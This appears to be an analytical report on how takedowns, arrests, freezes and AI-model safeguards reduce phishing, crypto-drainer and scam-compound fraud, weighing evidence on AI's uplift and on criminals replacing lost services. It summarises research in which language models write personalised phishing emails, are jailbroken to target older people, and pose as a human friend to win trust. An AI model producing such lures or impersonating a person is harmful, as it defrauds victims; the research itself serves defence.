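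Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Because these are break-ins rather than completed frauds, we can't use the figure to work out how much money closing the service saved.

The service's rapid growth is a problem for the argument. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes it as quickly becoming one of the top phishing services, when it was only about seven months old. Investigators also found that its makers had largely "vibe coded" it, meaning language models wrote most of the software. If a small team can build a leading service this way in a few months, a replacement may appear within a few months of a shutdown.

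### A year of closures

EvilTokens was one of several rented services that Microsoft and its partners acted against in 2026.

| Month | Service | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| January | RedVDS | Servers for phishing and fraud, at $24 a month |
| March | Tycoon 2FA | Phishing tools for taking over accounts |
| September | EvilTokens | Phishing tools and AI analysis of stolen inboxes |
| October | YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man | Ready-made phishing websites and messages |

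The October action involved far more messages than the others. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* that the three services had sent more than 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January and earned their operators tens of millions of dollars. Iron Man alone offered more than 2,300 pages imitating organizations such as postal companies, banks and tax agencies. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, working with Japan's National Police Agency, obtained a US court order to seize and redirect some of the services' domains. No one was arrested and no servers were seized, so this action probably did less lasting damage than the one against EvilTokens.

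The action against RedVDS is the best sign so far that shutting down a service can have a lasting effect. Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) describes civil cases in the United States and Britain, and server seizures by German and other European police. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* reports that RedVDS had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure by the time Microsoft moved against Tycoon 2FA. Tycoon 2FA had handed work to RedVDS, so damage to one service could disrupt another.

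Technology Record adds that some other operators shut down or moved to closed channels to avoid legal trouble. Hidden services are harder for the police to watch but also harder for new criminals to find. That could matter most for fraudsters with little skill or few contacts, who gain the most from renting.

However, a service can lose nearly all its servers while its customers continue their attacks using other services. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) acknowledges that attackers often move to alternatives, including Tycoon 2FA, after a popular tool goes down. Microsoft argues that this keeps any one service from staying dominant and steadily raises the cost and risk of crime. But customers would also move if a closure had achieved almost nothing, so the movement alone doesn't support Microsoft's interpretation.

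Prices would be better evidence of whether closures work. If closures make phishing services scarce or risky to run, the remaining services should be able to charge more. Many services advertise openly, so investigators could track their prices before and after each closure.

Even a large price rise might not deter many customers. Someone who subscribed to EvilTokens for seven months would have paid about $5,000. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which has mostly dealt with this kind of fraud, asked banks to freeze an average of nearly $300,000 per incident in 2025. Smaller frauds are less likely to reach that team, so the typical theft is probably lower, but one success could still pay for years of subscriptions. Fear of arrest would probably deter more customers than the price.

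Closures may be more effective if they come faster than criminals can rebuild. The action against EvilTokens was the 40th court-authorised disruption by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which filed its first case in 2008. That is an average of about two a year, but 2026 has had several. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026), the company now tracks how criminals rebuild and removes their new domains faster. If a new service takes about seven months to become a leader, yearly raids would leave it several months to profit from its position, but raids every three months might not.

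### Arrests in Ukraine

Police can also arrest the people who use these services. On 1 September 2026, Ukraine's security service (the SBU) and National Police announced they had broken up a network in Kyiv that used drainers to steal from people in the European Union. The network employed dozens of IT specialists, who face up to 12 years in prison, according to 24 Канал's *До 1 миллиона долларов в месяц* (2026).

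The SBU alleges that the network handled up to $1 million in stolen funds a month during its most profitable periods (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine says it busted a Kyiv crypto ring*). Scam Sniffer's drainer total for 2025 averages about $7 million a month. If the network took half its peak amount every month, its takings would be equivalent to 7% of that total, which is a lot for one raid. But if the network rented its drainer, the supplier can still work with its other affiliates. If the network's specialists wrote the drainer, the raid may have removed a supplier too.

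Ukrainian police also arrested four people over call centres that sold fake investments, mainly to Germans. The callers posed as financial advisers, helped victims open exchange accounts and had them send crypto to the gang's wallets. Investigators have identified 135 German victims who lost more than €4.3 million in total, an average of about €32,000 each (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine arrests four in $5 million crypto scam targeting Germans*).

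Officers searched more than 50 properties and found just over $90,000 in cash, less than 2% of the losses. They also seized crypto wallets, which may hold more. Either way, most of the benefit will come from protecting the people the call centres would have defrauded next. The alleged leader is in custody, and someone who can organise call centres across a country is harder to replace than a caller.

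Antoniuk also reports that corrupt law enforcement officials allegedly protected some of Ukraine's illegal call centres. Foreign companies can identify a gang and trace its money, but they need honest local police to make the arrests. The same problem arises on a larger scale with scam compounds.

### Scam compounds

Romance-baiting needs far more labour than a drainer does, even if a model drafts the replies. Compounds in Southeast Asia provide the workers, many of them captive, along with the buildings, guards and internet connections.

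Other suppliers sell software to help those workers. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) examines several such tools and the companies behind them. One, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services based on language models and covers more than 100 languages. Another, SCRM Champion, manages conversations on 15 platforms, writes automatic replies and lets one scammer pass a victim to another.

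KT also added a role-playing chatbot powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. A user can give it information about an industry, which may help a worker with little education pose as an expert. Removing the chatbot could affect many gangs at once, but they could easily switch to ChatGPT, which many scam workers already use directly. Losing a system that tracks hundreds of victims might cause a gang more trouble than losing a translator.

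Scam compounds are harder to replace than software because they need land, buildings and often political protection. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with directing forced-labour scam compounds. It also sought forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions the same day, and the US sanctions covered 146 people and organisations connected with the group. Prince Group denies wrongdoing.

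U.S. sanctions bar American people and businesses from dealing with anyone on the sanctions list and freeze any property listed people have in the United States. Sanctions can cut a compound's owners off from banks, large exchanges and foreign investments, even if local police won't arrest them. But sanctions don't close the compound or free anyone inside, and a gang that rents rooms there can move with its workers to a compound whose owner isn't listed.

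Raids can free the workers but also put them at risk. If guards learn of a raid in advance, they may move the workers elsewhere. Workers who escape may have no passport or money, and the police may treat them as criminals because they did defraud people. In early 2025, a crackdown on compounds around Myawaddy, in Myanmar, released more than 7,000 people. Many then waited weeks in crowded holding centres, with little food or medical care, because their governments were slow to bring them home.

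Arresting such workers does little to reduce fraud. The network in Poipet was already advertising for more, so a gang like that can replace those it loses. The workers are more useful as witnesses, since they know who gave the orders, which tools the gang rented and which victims are about to pay. They are more likely to talk if the police offer them shelter and a way home and don't threaten to prosecute them for what the gang forced them to do.

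## How much of the fraud depends on AI

Safeguards on AI models can prevent only the losses that AI adds. Suppose a gang could steal $10 million a year without AI and $12 million with it. A perfect safeguard would prevent only the extra $2 million, called the uplift, even if the gang used AI in every scam. Stopping the payments at a bank or exchange could prevent all $12 million in losses.

The saving also depends on what the gang would use instead. If it lost access to ChatGPT, moved to a downloaded model and still stole $11.5 million, the safeguard would save only $500,000. Most published evidence compares fraud with AI to fraud without it, so it can overstate how much fraud one AI company could prevent.

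Counting scams that involve AI doesn't measure uplift either. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites an FBI count of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million, or about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. Victims can report AI only when they notice it, and few would notice that a model had translated a friendly message. But some of the scams they reported might have worked just as well without AI, so the true uplift could be above or below 4%.

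### Gangs that buy AI tools

Burns Koven told the Senate that scam operations with links to AI vendors took 4.5 times as much money as others. Chainalysis counted an operation as linked if it could see a crypto payment from it to a Chinese vendor of face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models. Many of these vendors sell through Telegram. Operations with no visible payment went into the comparison group.

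| | Visible payment to an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

If AI caused the whole difference in average revenue, it would account for 78% of the revenue of the operations that bought AI tools. It would account for none of it if those operations were already that much larger before they bought the tools. The averages fit either explanation because they don't show how any operation changed after its purchase.

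The size of the operations probably explains much of the gap. A gang with 300 staff has more use for face-swapping software than a lone scammer, and more money to buy it. It also makes more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find one that went to an AI vendor. So large operations would tend to be counted in the AI group even if the tools didn't help them.

Burns Koven's figures for other purchases support this explanation. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The scammers who buy supplies probably run serious businesses, while the others include many whose scams are tiny or fail. That is more plausible than a set of ready-made web pages multiplying a scammer's income by 688. Scammers who buy AI probably run serious businesses too.

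Another flaw could make the comparison understate AI's effect. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so a gang that pays for ChatGPT by card would count as having no link to AI, even if AI helps it.

Burns Koven also suggests that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. But dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI group and $133 for the others, which is little sign that the AI group's victims sent more money at a time. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average. The AI group earned more mainly because it received more payments, which could be due to AI or simply to having more staff.

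The figures come from two sets of operations, and Chainalysis did not report how many people either set contacted, so nobody can calculate what share of them paid. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* therefore goes further than the data allow when it describes the figures as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

Scammers received more than $12 billion in crypto in each of the five years to 2025, according to Burns Koven. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the second of those years, so the industry was already very large without it. A rise from $12 billion to the $17 billion that Chainalysis projects for 2025 would be $5 billion, or 29% of the 2025 total. AI may have caused only part of that rise, or it may have added more than $5 billion if police and platforms would otherwise have reduced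 the total. Drainer losses fell by 83% in 2025 while AI tools were improving, so any help AI gave drainers was too small to offset whatever caused the fall.

### Better lures

Researchers can measure AI's effect on lures more directly by sending test emails and counting the clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial that also tested personalised emails. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. Some emails were generic, while others used details about the recipient from public web pages, a technique called spear phishing.

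| Type of email | Emails delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The researchers report a click rate of 10.0% for the emails that AI personalised because they divided clicks by emails sent for that group. Every rate in the table uses emails delivered instead.

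AI did no better than a person at writing a generic email, so better prose alone seems to add little. Its advantage was personalising thousands of emails cheaply. A human expert spent seven minutes on each target and got about two clicks per hour of work. The AI system took 45 seconds per email and cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. A criminal with one valuable target would still do better to write the email personally, but doing so for 3,000 ordinary targets would take an impractical 350 hours.

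The gain from personalising may be smaller than the table suggests. The personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. The choice of recipients matters, because click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on how much information was available about the recipient. The emails also differed in topic. The generic ones concerned a file-sharing password or a staff survey, while many of the personalised ones offered invitations to conferences or research projects.

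Safeguards at AI companies, such as bans and refusals, would have prevented little of the uplift in this trial, because the personalised emails came from open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware. This holds even though the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to create training examples for one of those models.

A smaller trial found that AI could match experts at writing personalised scam emails. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails and 54% for personalised emails, both those written by experts and those written by AI. Each group had about 25 people, so one extra click changes the rate by four percentage points. Participants had also told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied,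 which made it easier for the AI system to find the right person online.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They calculated this from costs and click rates, not from what criminals actually earn. The estimate fits password theft, where software can collect the passwords, better than romance-baiting, where a click leads to weeks of work. Both trials used models well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so AI may now personalise emails better than it did in either trial.

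Older people are a frequent target of fraud, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much AI increases fraud against them. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers in California, or 11%, clicked a link in an AI-written email. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so about one in 22 worked. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, and such emails might have worked just as often. The six AI models tested differed widely in how readily they refused to write the emails.

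One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently fallen for a real phishing scam but lost no money because his bank declined the transaction.

More personal detail can make a lure more convincing, but the details must be accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the United States each judged about eight phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The least personal emails mentioned only the participant's workplace. The next levels added the participant's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project.

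The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level. The share who chose to open it rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest, and only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. Participants had supplied the colleague's name and the project themselves, whereas a criminal would have to find them first.

Participants also noticed mistakes. One rejected an email about lesson plans because he or she never wrote any. Similarly, Czybik and colleagues found that among real recipients, staff with the most public information about them clicked least on the personalised emails. Their models tended to paraphrase the longer profiles and lose the details that made an email personal.

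Everyone in Francia and colleagues' survey knew the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how often people would click at work. Because GPT-4o wrote all the emails, the survey measures how much personal details add to an email, whoever writes it. AI's contribution is to make those details cheaper to use.

Better lures make fraud harder to stop mainly at the distribution stage, where email providers and social networks have to recognise them. Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on 3,949 emails, and it flagged only one. Better lures make less difference at later stages, because a drainer still needs the victim's signature and a fake investment still needs a payment. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, recommends that organisations should assume attackers will get into some accounts, and should prepare to contain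 the damage.

### More conversations per worker

Labour limits how many people a romance-baiting gang can defraud. Gressel and colleagues examined one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them made first contact with victims and built their trust. The others took the money, managed the staff, laundered the proceeds or ran the technology. The researchers consider the contact and trust-building work suitable for automation because it consists of scripted text conversations.

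The 87% is an estimate of what AI could do, and it comes from a single division. It is not the share of the work AI already does or of the money it brings in. Workers had some of the same advantages before chatbots. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues, and a Chinese survivor had heard that a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200.

The 34 insiders mostly described AI that assisted a human worker. At least three quarters reported routine use of language tools, and at least three quarters reported face or voice fakes, for instance in short video calls. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as generating the opening messages or helping one worker reply to several victims at once. None reported an AI system running the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because using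 trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model.

That obstacle did not stop the dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated. But the studio sold the conversations themselves, so its success doesn't prove that AI could persuade someone to invest their savings.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI system that made small typing errors, waited before answering and started conversations after a silence. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks.

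On the last day, the AI and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, ten (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The participants also gave the AI higher scores for trust and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One said the AI's attention "made me feel heard and understood".

The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If the four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, only six people complied with just one partner, and all six chose the AI. A split that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the result would be fairly persuasive. If nobody complied with both, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the result would not be persuasive.

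The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, and these differences might matter. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and face punishment for missing a quota. Installing a free app is a small favour compared with sending thousands of dollars. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the study couldn't measure how many strangers would ignore the first message.

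The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that an AI system could pass as a friend for a week and do at least roughly as well as people with brief training. It does not show that AI makes romance-baiting two and a half times as profitable. The experiment also replaced the human entirely, whereas most of the insiders described workers who used AI for help. To measure how much AI helps those workers, researchers would have to compare them with similar workers who have no AI.

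If AI lets each worker handle more victims, the gang needs more social media accounts, which platforms may notice, and more victims pay at the same time. A bank that phones customers about suspicious payments would have to make more calls, while an automatic check of the destination address could handle the extra payments with little additional work. Launderers would have more money to move at cash-out, and exchanges and issuers would have more transfers to trace.

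### Translation and office work

Much of criminals' use of AI is for translation and record-keeping, and OpenAI judged that AI-generated content did not appear decisive in the operations it studied. This suggests the fraud would continue without AI, though perhaps less efficiently.

Translation could still matter a lot. A worker who speaks only Chinese can't keep up a friendship in Portuguese for two months without help. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees used ChatGPT to work in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, among other languages, so it may have opened up countries that the gangs had struggled to reach. But the gangs could already use older translation software. The uplift from ChatGPT is the extra money they make because it sounds more natural than that software, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

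### Lower skill

AI could also increase fraud by letting people with little skill take part. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for evidence of this in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found little. Skilled criminals used AI to check errors and write routine code, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts. Beginners also valued the company of other criminals, which a chatbot could not replace.

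Hughes and colleagues found that AI had disrupted areas that were already highly automated, including networks of fake social media accounts and some romance scams. It also helped criminals produce the emails they use to first approach victims. The researchers report encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream models have limited new harms, which is some of the best independent support for intervening at the model. However, their study covers the online cybercrime underground and leaves out organised crime groups such as those behind the scam compounds.

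Discussion on another forum also suggests limited interest in AI. Sundriyal and colleagues searched nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network, for 32 terms related to AI. The terms appeared in 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments, or 0.30%. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards, but 62% of them were in the hacking community. Only eight mentions were in the communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money.

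Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned AI, so the abstract overstates the case when it describes AI as saturating the communities where criminals share knowledge. A low count doesn't prove that few criminals use AI, since someone who translates messages with ChatGPT every day may never think it worth discussing on a forum. The small number of mentions at the later stages is more informative, because Dread users discussed laundering a lot and almost none of that discussion concerned AI.

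EvilTokens, the rented service that analysed stolen inboxes, suggests that AI can also lower the skill required through services built on a general chatbot. Some beginners may gain a lot from such a service, even if Hughes and colleagues are right that beginners gain little from the chatbot itself.

If AI brings more people into fraud, website hosts and the police will be the first to have more work, because new criminals need landing pages and rented tools, and there would be more of them to catch. Wallets and exchanges may find beginners easier to stop, since people who rent the same drainer send victims the same kinds of signing request.

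### Measuring the losses that AI adds

AI companies and tracing firms could measure how much AI helps scammers by combining their records. OpenAI knows when it banned each scam network, and the network's conversations may include the crypto addresses it gave to victims. A firm such as Chainalysis could compare the money arriving at those addresses before and after the ban, and do the same for similar networks that kept their accounts. It would also have to look for new addresses, because a network that changed wallets after a ban would otherwise appear to have stopped.

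If the gang's revenue fell after the ChatGPT ban and stayed down even after it had tried other models, the lasting drop would be the amount the ban saved victims. If revenue didn't change, the gang either didn't depend on ChatGPT or quickly found a substitute. Seized chat logs could help distinguish these two explanations by showing whether workers went back to writing their own messages.

Chainalysis could also improve its comparison using only its own data. It knows the date of each payment to an AI vendor, so it could measure how an operation's revenue changed after its first purchase. It could then compare that operation with others of the same size that bought similar tools six months later. If both groups grew equally before the second group bought the tools, the AI tools probably didn't cause the growth.

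Police may already have records they could use to find out how AI helps. Scam servers can contain lists of victims, the staff who dealt with them and the amounts the victims paid. If AI improves lures, more of the people a gang contacts should reply. If it saves labour, each worker should handle more victims, even if the share who pay stays the same. If it lowers the skill required, new workers should bring in money sooner.

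Researchers could test the effect of AI translation by comparing countries. If ChatGPT helped gangs reach new victims, losses should have risen faster after 2022 in places whose languages older software translated badly. Researchers would have to allow for changes in how many victims report fraud, but many police forces already publish the figures needed to start.

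## How quickly criminals replace what is taken away

Closing an account or seizing a website prevents little fraud if the gang replaces it the same day, and more if a replacement takes weeks, costs a lot or works badly. Researchers have mostly measured this for other kinds of online crime, beginning with spam.

### Following spam to the bank

In 2010, much spam email advertised online shops selling medicines, replica watches and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced these businesses from the message to the payment. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified the domains and servers behind the shops. Then they placed more than 100 orders to learn which banks took the card payments.

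Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers weighted this figure by spam volume, so it may not match the banks' share of sales. They also assumed that all of a brand's websites used the same bank, which their purchases largely confirmed.

Dependence on a few suppliers matters only if others are hard to find. Although one registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, a spammer who lost a domain could buy another elsewhere for under $1. Thousands of companies sold cheap hosting. But a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, could take weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days.

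Levchenko and colleagues measured the harm to the criminals as the cost of a replacement plus the revenue they lose while waiting for it. By that measure, the bank was the best place to intervene. This was a prediction, because hardly anyone had yet tried closing the criminals' accounts there.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Within a year, trademark owners were buying from shops to identify their merchant accounts, then complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 sales networks over two years by placing orders themselves. Like drainer services, these networks paid affiliates a commission for bringing in customers. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

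The researchers then checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same network:

| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint made a network much more likely to change banks, but hardly more likely to stop selling. Changing banks was expensive, because banks held back part of a risky merchant's revenue to cover refunds, and a network that lost its account could forfeit that reserve. In many cases the reserve exceeded $1 million.

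Software accounts were successfully replaced less often than pharmacy accounts, which the combined figures don't show. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts (38%) had no working successor, compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts (13%). These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support them. One software network told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that all the others had closed too.

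McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of one large software company. It complained about every network selling its products and then about each new account those networks opened, so even a bank that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them. Nobody pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly, and the pharmacies also had more money and experience.

The pharmacies adapted, but with difficulty. Around 2010, about 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines. By mid-2012, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics, which exposed the account to heavy fines. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, and one affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Two software networks adapted more easily, by no longer selling the complaining company's products.

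Criminal payment companies also learned to recognise investigators. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a later talk by McCoy, describes how they shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. An intervention can become less effective as its targets learn how it works.

### Where crypto differs from cards

Crypto fraud also depends on a few businesses near the end of the chain, mainly stablecoin issuers and large exchanges. A launderer who loses an account at a large exchange needs another person's identity to open a new one. A freeze can also take money the gang already has, much as a pharmacy could lose its reserve when its merchant account was closed.

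The comparison fails for payments. A pharmacy needed a bank's approval to accept cards, whereas a scammer can create a new crypto address in seconds, for free and without approval. Visa could also threaten every bank in its network, but no organisation has that authority over every exchange. Some tokens also have no issuer that could freeze them.

Crypto has also become a better substitute for cards. McCoy and colleagues report that some sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but failed because customers who wanted cheap software could go elsewhere. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that websites selling cyberattacks saw their revenue fall significantly when PayPal closed their accounts in 2017, but they switched to crypto. Scammers can move romance-baiting victims to crypto even more easily, because they have weeks to explain how to buy it.

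The 2012 results therefore support closing cash-out accounts persistently, but they don't show that crypto payments are as easy to disrupt as card payments were.

### Marketplaces for launderers

The closest test in crypto so far came in May 2025, when Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee, the largest guarantee marketplace. These marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the seller has delivered. Launderers and suppliers of scam tools use them because buyers and sellers don't trust each other. After the removal, user numbers at a rival, Tudou Guarantee, more than doubled, and its transactions soon matched Huione's, according to research by the tracing firm Elliptic described in Batycka's *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*.

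Huione had prepared for this by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024, five months before Telegram acted (The Hacker News, *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace*, 2026). The trade survived the closure, which the British defence think tank RUSI likens to a rebranding. RUSI puts Tudou's later transactions at $14.6 billion, while *The Tudou Succession*, by the security firm Flare, puts the total over Tudou's whole life at roughly $12 billion.

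Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Three platforms each announced that they had acquired it, but Flare found that much of the trade went to a fourth, Xinbi. Telegram had acted against Xinbi too, but Xinbi had recovered and grown. Elliptic's chief scientist, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that Telegram was no longer taking any action against these marketplaces. In 2011, by contrast, the software company pursued every new account.

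### Websites that sell attacks

Police have had more practice with booters, businesses that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of internet traffic and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One booter quickly reopened at a new domain.

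The best data on recovery come from a larger operation four years later, in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but with 80–90% fewer visits than before.

After the seizures, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks as customers found other suppliers. The two largest booters had escaped the seizures, and small new ones opened. Attacks also tend to dip around Christmas, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop. If attacks fell by 30% for six weeks and then returned to normal, the operation prevented about 3.5% of a year's attacks. That is about 12% of what a year-long 30% drop would have prevented, so replacement over the year was about 88%.

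The operators also got better at rebuilding. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The median time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours to two.

Some measures aimed at customers did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

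The agency also ran fake booters, which drew about 7,000 visits in two months and showed a warning to anyone who signed up. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that customers may stop buying if they fear that the next site belongs to the police.

Some experimental evidence supports making criminal suppliers unreliable. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) compared two ways of interfering with an online market, one aimed at ratings and the other at deliveries. Stopping only some of the deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. An experiment is very different from a criminal forum, but the result suggests that police may be able to hurt a service without closing it completely.

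Warnings would probably work better on someone thinking of renting a drainer than on the managers of a scam compound. Many booter customers are teenagers who think the attacks are legal, whereas the managers know they are committing fraud.

### Tycoon 2FA

The 2026 takedown of Tycoon 2FA shows how much estimates of criminals' recovery time depend on what observers count. Criminals rented this phishing service to take over email accounts, even those protected by a second security check. On 4 March, Europol announced that police and companies had seized 330 of its domains.

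CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days, then fully recovered. No one had reported any arrests. Barracuda, another security company, saw a longer decline. It found that a month after the takedown, Tycoon attacks had dropped by 77% but still exceeded two million a month, according to ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*. The findings may differ because each company sees only its own customers.

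Barracuda saw Tycoon attacks decline, but attacks using Tycoon and three of its rivals rose in total from roughly 20 million to more than 23 million, SecurityWeek reports. An investigator who counted only Tycoon attacks would have missed this increase. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) explains that rivals took Tycoon's customers and often reused its tools, while some affiliates kept running their own copies of its code.

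Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says Tycoon probably became popular because two earlier services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365, were disrupted. After Tycoon's own takedown, some of its users appear to have turned to the login trick that EvilTokens sold.

The measured effect of a takedown also depends on the date chosen for comparison. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) counts 11,199 attempts against its customers in July 2025 but only 885 in the month before the takedown. Attempts then rose to 1,470 over the rest of March, before falling to 631 in April. Comparing April with the previous July would credit the police with a fall that had almost all happened before they acted. Similarly, the security company SpyCloud found that activity from StealC, a program that steals passwords, was already more than 90% below its January peak when StealC's servers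 went offline.

### Estimating the loss averted

A simple formula puts replacement alongside the other things that determine how much a measure saves:

**Loss averted = total loss × share passing the stage × share stopped in time × (1 − replacement)**

The share passing the stage is the fraction of the loss that comes from frauds the measure could reach. Replacement is the fraction of the stopped loss that criminals then steal by another route. If replacement is 0.8, criminals still steal 80 cents of every dollar the measure stops.

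Suppose victims would lose $1,000,000 if nobody intervened. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Measure | Share passing the stage | Share stopped in time | Replacement | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard at the AI model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $60,000 |
| Block in the wallet | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | $49,000 |
| Freeze at an exchange or issuer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | $60,000 |

The model safeguard covers services that carry $500,000 of the fraud. It stops $300,000 of that, but the gangs still take $240,000 by other means, so it saves $60,000. The freeze stops a much smaller share but saves the same amount, because the gangs can't replace money already in a frozen account.

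Assuming zero replacement is favorable to the estimate of what the freeze achieves, because a gang that loses $60,000 this way may try to take it from new victims. Also, the freeze saves the original victims $60,000 only if they get the money back.

Each measure has a different weakness. If AI companies could cut replacement from 0.8 to 0.4, the saving at the model would triple, from $60,000 to $180,000. Perfect detection with replacement still at 0.8 would raise it only to $100,000. The freeze is limited mainly by speed, and raising the share stopped in time from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its saving to $120,000. The wallet block already stops most of the fraud that reaches it, so even perfect detection would add only $21,000.

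However, AI companies may be unable to bring replacement down to 40%, because a banned gang could go back to working without AI. The gang in the earlier example could still steal $10 million of its $12 million that way, so its replacement can't fall below 83%, no matter how well the companies cooperate. The $180,000 is possible only if AI accounts for at least 60% of what the gangs steal.

### Combining the measures

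The three savings add up to $169,000, but using all three measures together might save less. If the measures worked independently, the wallet block and the freeze would apply only to the fraud that earlier measures had missed, and the total would be about $160,000. If they all caught the same careless criminals, the total could be as low as $60,000.

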